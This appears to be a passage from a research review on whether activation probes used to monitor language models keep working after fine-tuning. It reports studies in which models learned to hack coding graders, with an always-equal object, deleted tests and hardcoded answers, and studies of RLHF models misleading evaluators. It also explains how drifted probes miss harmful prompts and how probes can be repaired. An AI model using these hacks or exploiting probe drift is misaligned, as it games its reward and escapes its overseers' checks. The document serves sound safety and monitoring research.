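The inputs used to measure the changes may matter more, because the theory of feature distortion predicts that training changes activations most for inputs like the training data. Half of Nabi's prompts were maths problems, some from GSM8K, the dataset in the trained model's name. Wu and Tang trained on code but measured the directions with sentences unrelated to code, so their result doesn't rule out larger changes on programming prompts. Still, their shortcut direction remained useful on the task itself, separating hacking responses from others with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as verbosity and code style.

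The models may also have changed by very different amounts. In Nabi's comparison, activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.76 across layers and 0.49 in the last layer. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined checkpoints that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone and found an average cosine of at least 0.9998. The direction for harmful requests had also barely moved, with a cosine of at least 0.999. Tsatsos dropped these checkpoints from the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes. Nabi did not train the public model, so its larger change may come from something other than the reinforcement learning.

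A model's behaviour can change a lot while its internal direction for that behaviour barely changes. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tracked a model through preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The share of answers that followed the text in the prompt rose from 58% to 96%, but the direction for this behaviour kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original.

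Part of the drop in Nabi's study could also come from how easy the concept is to separate. A classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.99, and many directions can capture a distinction that easy. Even in the original model, the direction from class averages and the direction from a fitted probe had an average cosine of only 0.85. Nabi's perfect AUROC comes from refitted probes, so it doesn't show how well the old probes would have done.

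Reward hacking doesn't seem to explain why the two results differ. Wu and Tang's directions were stable whether or not the models hacked, and Nabi's turned in a model apparently trained on ordinary school maths. A more likely explanation is that a direction turns when training greatly changes the activations for the inputs used to measure it. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment falls in between, since it tested frozen probes on the task the models had trained on and found that the probes' scores shifted a lot but their ranking got only modestly worse.

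### Tracking how a model judges fixed solutions

A model's outputs change during training, so a probe applied to them may detect a change in behaviour rather than in the concept. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) avoided this by showing the model the same solutions at every checkpoint, including honest solutions, hacks that passed the grader without solving the task, and ordinary failures.

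Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 14B on programming problems with a grader that had three loopholes. One let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. The share of tests the model passed rose to 86% on this grader. On a complete set of tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers also built a direction in the activations for each of the three abilities. The table shows the training step at which each ability first passed a set level:

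| Ability | In the activations | In the model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the grader accepts it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the grader | 96 | 103 |

The model became better at judging correctness before sustained hacking of the grader began around step 164. This is some evidence that a flawed reward can sharpen the intended concept.

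The hacks are the most informative cases because they pass the grader without being correct. At step 40, the model's reasoning contained arguments that the solution was correct in 82% of hacks. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of hacks the reasoning described the solution as wrong. The early improvement in judging correctness was an average over all kinds of solution, which evidently hid many mistakes on hacks.

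The results from the activations are harder to interpret. The direction for judging correctness had an AUROC of 0.86 on new examples, but its labels were the judges' scores for the model's replies, so it measures how well the model assesses a solution, not whether the solution is correct. Beigi and colleagues also fitted each direction at step 200 and applied it to earlier checkpoints. A low score at step 10 could mean that the model lacked the ability or that it represented the ability in a different direction then. Refitting a probe at every checkpoint, with the full tests as labels, would distinguish these possibilities.

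In a further experiment, they switched at step 180 to a reward based on the complete tests. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when they asked the model about the fixed set of hacks, it still showed all three abilities for about 73% of them, so the better reward had changed its behavior without removing its understanding of the exploit. After they restored the flawed grader, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps.

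Removing the three directions from the activations cut hacking by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy hardly changed when there was no grader to exploit (61% before, 59% after). The directions therefore seem to contribute to hacking, but removing them also increased ordinary failures under the grader.

### Training on human approval

Human approval is another reward that a model can earn without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this on programming and on questions about long passages. The researchers found that people judging the code wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. To imitate these judges, they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, much like the two-test grader.

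After the training, the share of the model's programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. People approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

People also accepted far more wrong answers on the questions about passages, but that result is less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to game. The reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no sign of the original effect, but they also used a newer model and different prompts. Wen and colleagues reply that real evaluators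 often can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe. The method had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On their own models it did little better than chance, even after they replaced the probe's simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings.

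This doesn't show that training erased the models' concept of correctness. The original direction came from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", so those examples didn't concern whether code works. In the deliberately trained model, the faulty code appeared with a trigger, which may have produced an unusual internal state that such a direction can detect. A model that has learned to write persuasive but wrong programs needn't have such a state. To measure distortion, Wen and colleagues would have needed to fit a probe for correctness with trusted labels before and after training.

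Some evidence suggests that a more specific probe would do better. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) on models that had learned to hack a coding reward. Probes for that kind of task, refitted after the training, could still separate hacked code from honest code, while refitted probes for general deception did much worse.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a newer study of training on user satisfaction, also suggests that models keep track of the truth. It used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure the link between the facts a model had received and what it then claimed. Training on immediate user satisfaction reduced this from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's beliefs, which the study estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions, changed less, so the training seems mainly to have weakened the connection between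 what the model believed and what it told the user. Multiple-choice answers are outputs, so this result can't show whether the truth had become easier or harder to read from the activations.

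## What this means for monitoring a model with probes

A monitor built on a probe has to keep working when the model changes. In most of the experiments so far, the intended concept remained after fine-tuning, but probes trained beforehand often gave wrong readings, as with the bluffing models whose scores moved past the old threshold. Several AI developers now run probes on models that the public uses, so they need to know how often this happens and how to repair a probe when trusted labels are scarce.

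### Where developers use probes

Google DeepMind runs probes on public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the main attraction is cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost, while a second language model that reads every conversation could double the total cost. In their system, prompts with probe scores below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold count as harmful, and a language model decides the cases in between.

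In 2026, OpenAI introduced "activation classifiers" for two GPT-5.6 models to detect biological, chemical and cyber harm in higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it. On a deliberately hard test set, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones, but these figures measure all stages of the system combined. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

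*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a linear probe that works with a second classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe cut the extra computation to about an eighth of what the same two-stage design needed without it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, which is more relevant here because it concerns the training itself.

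The probes these developers describe for deployed models mostly detect misuse by people. They don't detect whether the model's answers are true. OpenAI does monitor GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, but that system reads the model's written reasoning, actions and messages instead of its activations. A probe for truth or correct code would have the same drift problem as a misuse probe, and its labels would be harder to get.

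A second check gives only partial protection against drift. If fine-tuning lowers every score in a system like Gemini's, more harmful prompts fall below the lower threshold and never reach the language model for a second check. OpenAI reduces this risk by also running its older topic classifiers and sending content on for review if any of the classifiers flags it.

Probes can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones, so a team measuring the effect of fine-tuning has to use the same inputs before and after. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists three obstacles to wider use of probes: accuracy, flagging the right moment in a conversation, and computing overhead. It doesn't list drift after fine-tuning, which can be just as damaging.

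### How often old probes fail after an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan fitted linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Both models were already assistants before the updates. The probes covered four properties:

- *harmfulness*, or whether a prompt asks for something harmful;
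- *privacy*, or whether a text contains personal information;
- *high stakes*, or whether a situation is serious, tested on artificial sentences;
- *refusal*, or whether a prompt is really unsafe or only sounds unsafe.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The other seven used low-rank adapters. Duan trained adapters on general instructions, safety and privacy, and tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh update was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model. With six layers and five random training samples per probe, this would have made 2,880 combinations, or "cells", but three forms of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

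| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The fine-tuning data was ordinary, with no deliberately wrong labels, so a probe can go stale without any flaw in the feedback. A team that finds a stale probe after training on flawed feedback therefore can't assume the flaws made it stale.

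The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only about eight distinct fine-tuned models, each measured many times, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. Merging an adapter hardly changes what the model computes, and the merged and unmerged versions failed in almost exactly the same cells, so each pair counts as one model. All of the models used adapters, and full fine-tuning could give different results.

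The results also depended heavily on what the probe detected:

| Probe | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Rotation that would cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57% | 36° |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 38° |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 45° |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | 50° |

The percentages in this table include quantized models, which makes the privacy probe look safer under fine-tuning than it was. Only 16 of the 840 quantized cells had a large drop, so at least 344 of the privacy probe's 420 fine-tuned cells (82%) must have had one. For the refusal probe, at most 12% of fine-tuned cells had a large drop.

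Duan suggests that the privacy probe got worse because personal information is a narrow surface feature, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness, and because some of the adapters were trained directly on text containing personal information. But the probe's AUROC fell by a similar amount (0.13 to 0.15) in all three updates that Duan later used to test repairs, including safety training, so training on such text can't be the whole reason.

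The starting AUROC may explain part of the difference. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a rotation by an angle θ changes the AUROC from Φ(z) to Φ(z cos θ). The last column of the table applies this formula to each probe's starting AUROC. A probe that begins with widely separated classes can tolerate a larger rotation, and the order of the angles matches the order of the failure rates. But harmfulness and privacy had failure rates of 36% and 57% even though they can tolerate almost the same rotation in this calculation, so something else must matter too.

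### From AUROC to missed cases

The harmfulness probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but a monitor needs a strict threshold because most prompts are harmless and a looser one would raise too many false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, Duan found that the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell by a median of 0.10.

That means the probe misses another 100 of every 1,000 harmful prompts. If it had caught 800 before the update, it would now catch 700, and its misses would rise by half, from 200 to 300. The high-stakes probe would miss another 117 per 1,000, the privacy probe 67 and the refusal probe 33.

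These medians again include the quantized models, which hardly changed, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. The medians are also rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate means only one or two prompts. At a 5% rate, which is easier to measure, the harmfulness probe would miss another 87 per 1,000 and the privacy probe another 138.

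Keeping the false-alarm rate fixed also requires choosing a new threshold for the updated model. A team that keeps the old threshold may get many more false alarms or misses, as Shire and Kim found with ordinary public releases.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the refitted probes regained a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. This suggests that the updates had moved the concepts without erasing them.

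Refitting needs labels, so Duan also tried a method that doesn't. It uses a matrix A, called a realignment map, to translate the new model's activations into the old model's:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models, and record the old activations h and the new activations h′ at the same layer.
2. Choose A so that Ah′ is as close as possible to h across those prompts.
3. Give the translated activations to the old probe, so that score = w·(Ah′) + b.

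The score equals (Aᵀw)·h′ + b, so the map turns the old probe's direction w into a new direction, Aᵀw, which the team can apply directly to the new model. Once the team has fitted the map, the monitor takes no more compute to run than before and no longer needs the old model.

Duan tested this on 216 cells, fitting the map on separate prompts. The old probe still worked well enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The definition of a repair was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. But the two probes with the largest failures recovered almost completely. With the best version of the map, the privacy probe reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probe reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts both made the probes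 much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's activations correctly.

In the two-dimensional example, if fine-tuning rotates every activation by 60°, such a map rotates them back, and the old probe's AUROC rises from 0.76 back to 0.92. If fine-tuning instead shrinks the distance between correct and wrong programs, the map can stretch the activations again, but this also stretches the variation within each group, so the AUROC stays at 0.61.

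Realignment can also fail when the distortion is uneven, for example if fine-tuning rotates the representations of short programs by 120° and leaves those of long programs unchanged. A map fitted only on short programs would rotate the long ones by 120° in the opposite direction. The old probe's AUROC on long programs would then fall from 0.92 without the map to 0.24 with it. The prompts used for realignment therefore need to cover every kind of input the monitor will receive.

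A team that has kept the original model could also run it on the new model's outputs and apply the old probe to its activations. This avoids drift, but it requires a full extra pass for every text. It also measures how the old model represents the text, so it can't detect anything that only the new model represents.

### Why truth stayed in place while refusal moved

Some concepts may be less likely to drift because the model learned them before fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They built a truth direction from the average activations on true and false statements from five sets of facts, then tested it on a sixth.

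In Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained model's direction worked about as well on the post-trained versions as a direction built from those versions. Across six sets of facts, its accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher. Adding it to the activations flipped the models' answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively.

The direction for refusing a request was different. It had a very low cosine similarity with its counterpart in the pretrained model. Du and colleagues tested it by removing it from the assistant's activations on harmful prompts, which should stop refusals, and adding it on harmless prompts, which should cause them:

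| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the activations | 98% | 0% |
| The assistant itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version with only supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 98% |
| The pretrained model | 95% | 8% |

This seems to conflict with Duan's results, where the refusal probe was the most stable of the four. One reason is that the studies cover different stages of training. The pretrained Llama refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so it had to learn refusal largely during post-training. Duan's models already refused harmful requests before the updates began.

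The two studies also measured different things. Duan's probe classifies prompts as unsafe or merely unsafe-sounding, while Du and colleagues tested whether a direction can cause or prevent a refusal. A model may recognise unsafe requests much as it did before fine-tuning, even if new directions now connect that recognition to its behaviour. The probe's high starting AUROC also helps, because even a fairly large rotation would lower it only slightly.

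A team should therefore be more suspicious of probes trained before fine-tuning when they detect behaviour that the fine-tuning teaches. Old truth probes are more likely to keep working, but Du and colleagues used simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and feedback on such facts is seldom wrong. Their result doesn't show that the truth direction is equally stable for difficult questions that raters get wrong.

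### Labels are scarcest where the feedback was wrong

Trusted labels are hardest to get for the inputs on which training went wrong. A team with few trusted labels has three main options.

Developers could refit the probe on cases that people can easily check. The Alice and Bob experiment supports this to some extent, since probes fitted on easy questions still did fairly well on hard ones. But easy cases are often the ones that the feedback got right, so a refitted probe could learn "passes these tests" instead of "is correct". If the errors in the feedback are mostly on hard cases, training may also have changed the activations differently for hard and easy cases.

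This is less of a problem if the team can find cases that are easy to check but that the feedback still got wrong. For the two-test grader, the team could thoroughly test short programs that the grader had passed and use the ones that fail as examples of the grader's mistakes.

Another option is to reuse labels from before the training. A program that experts found to be wrong is still wrong after the model has changed, so the team can run the old programs through the new model and refit the probe. But reinforcement learning changes what a model writes, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment the wrong programs became harder to read, so an old collection may contain nothing like them.

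Realignment needs no new labels, but it assumes that the old probe was right. If that probe detected the answer the model was about to give instead of the intended concept, realignment will restore that fault. The method also assumes that one linear map fits all the relevant inputs and that the new activations still contain the concept. Duan didn't test realignment after training on wrong labels, so it may work less well there than it did in the 111 successful repairs.

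If a team has few trusted labels, it is probably sensible to realign first and use the labels for testing, because testing a probe takes far fewer labels than fitting one. Suppose the team has 50 correct and 50 wrong programs, all of which passed the flawed grader. If a probe's AUROC on them is 0.80, the margin of error is about 0.09 either way. That is precise enough to show that the probe does better than guessing, but not to detect a small drop in AUROC. A new probe with thousands of weights would badly overfit if it were trained on the same 100 programs.

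### Detecting reward hacking from activations

For some kinds of reward hacking, researchers can produce labels in bulk by examining the finished code. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3 8B to solve programming problems in up to three rounds of writing and testing. In some runs the model could edit the test file, and in others it could edit only its own solution. An AI judge and a simple rule determined whether each attempt contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or an answer written directly into the code.

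The best detector using only activations ranked shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.987. Simple features of the finished files did almost as well, at 0.985, and combining the two gave 0.997. Activations had a clearer advantage when the model couldn't edit the tests (0.997 against 0.973). They can also provide a warning before the code is finished. The detector's AUROC was already 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's last answer.

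The choice of labels strongly affected how well the detectors worked. A team might label an attempt as reward hacking only if it fools the grader, meaning that the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. When the model could edit the tests, only 333 of the 2,478 shortcuts in the test data succeeded. Detectors trained on successful hacks learned to classify failed ones as legitimate attempts. As a result, three detectors that used activations ranked shortcuts with AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65, and two of them did worse than chance. When trained on labels for every attempted shortcut, they reached 0.96 to 0.998. The activations contained the information in both cases, but the detectors trained on success labels had learned a different concept.

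Labels can also lead a probe to detect the wrong property. Jiang and colleagues report that Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) labelled code by whether it came from a model trained to hack or from a control model. A probe fitted on such labels might detect which model wrote the code rather than whether the code contains a hack, much as Zolfaghari's probes could tell apart adapters trained on data unrelated to honesty.

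The high scores in *HackTrace* depend on the test conditions. The prompts allowed or encouraged shortcuts; without such prompts, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. Detectors recognised new kinds of shortcut in the solution with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.76 to 0.82 for tampering with tests when their training data excluded it. On a different benchmark with planted opportunities to cheat, one version of the detector reached 0.917, while the version that had done best in the main experiment fell to 0.634.

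A detector of reward hacking also can't replace a probe for correctness. The two-test grader rewards the program that steps through the odd positions, but that program is an ordinary mistake, so a good detector shouldn't flag it.

### Checks for a model trained on flawed feedback

The following checks start with the cheapest, so that a team uses its trusted labels only when it needs them.

1. Before the training, save the original model, the probe, its threshold and a fixed set of inputs with trusted labels. Include inputs that the feedback gets wrong. For the two-test grader, these are wrong programs that pass, and the team should compare them with correct programs that also pass.

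2. After the training, run the same inputs through both models and compare the old probe's scores, without using the labels. In the two-dimensional example, a shift of both groups raises the share of programs that the probe calls correct from 50% to 92%. A rotation by 60° leaves that share at 50%, but the correlation between each program's old and new scores falls to 0.63. The team therefore needs to look at both numbers. A change in either shows that the probe needs attention, though not whether its judgements have become worse.

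3. Use the trusted labels to measure the old probe's AUROC and its accuracy at the old threshold. Do this for all the inputs and then separately for those that passed the grader, where a high overall AUROC can hide failures. If the AUROC has held up but the accuracy has fallen, choose a new threshold on one part of the labelled set and confirm it on another.

4. If the AUROC has fallen, fit a realignment map and repeat the third check. The prompts for the map should include inputs like the training data as well as unrelated ones.

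5. If realignment doesn't help enough, refit the probe with trusted labels and test it on inputs that it hasn't seen. Refit it with shuffled labels too, as a control for memorising.

6. If the refitted probe fails as well, try other layers and tokens, then a small nonlinear probe. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish a concept that has moved, one that has disappeared from a layer, and one that survives in a form that linear probes can't read. The team should run the same probes on the original model, because the training can't have removed a concept that was never readable there.

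7. Compare the probe's mistakes with the model's own answers on the inputs that the feedback got wrong. If the two nearly always make the same mistakes, the probe may only be predicting the model's answer, and it will add little as a monitor.

8. Label a small sample of what the model now writes and test the probe on that. The saved inputs come from before the training, so they can't represent new kinds of error that the training produced.

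If these checks find several stale probes, the team may not have time to repair them all at once. Duan trained a predictor to estimate which probes were most likely to fail, using only information from before the update. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. Its advantage was small on a model it hadn't been trained on, so a team with a new model should use it only to decide which probes to check first.

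The team should also record whether any training stage used the probe's scores, because such training can make the probe less reliable, as Fel and colleagues explain.
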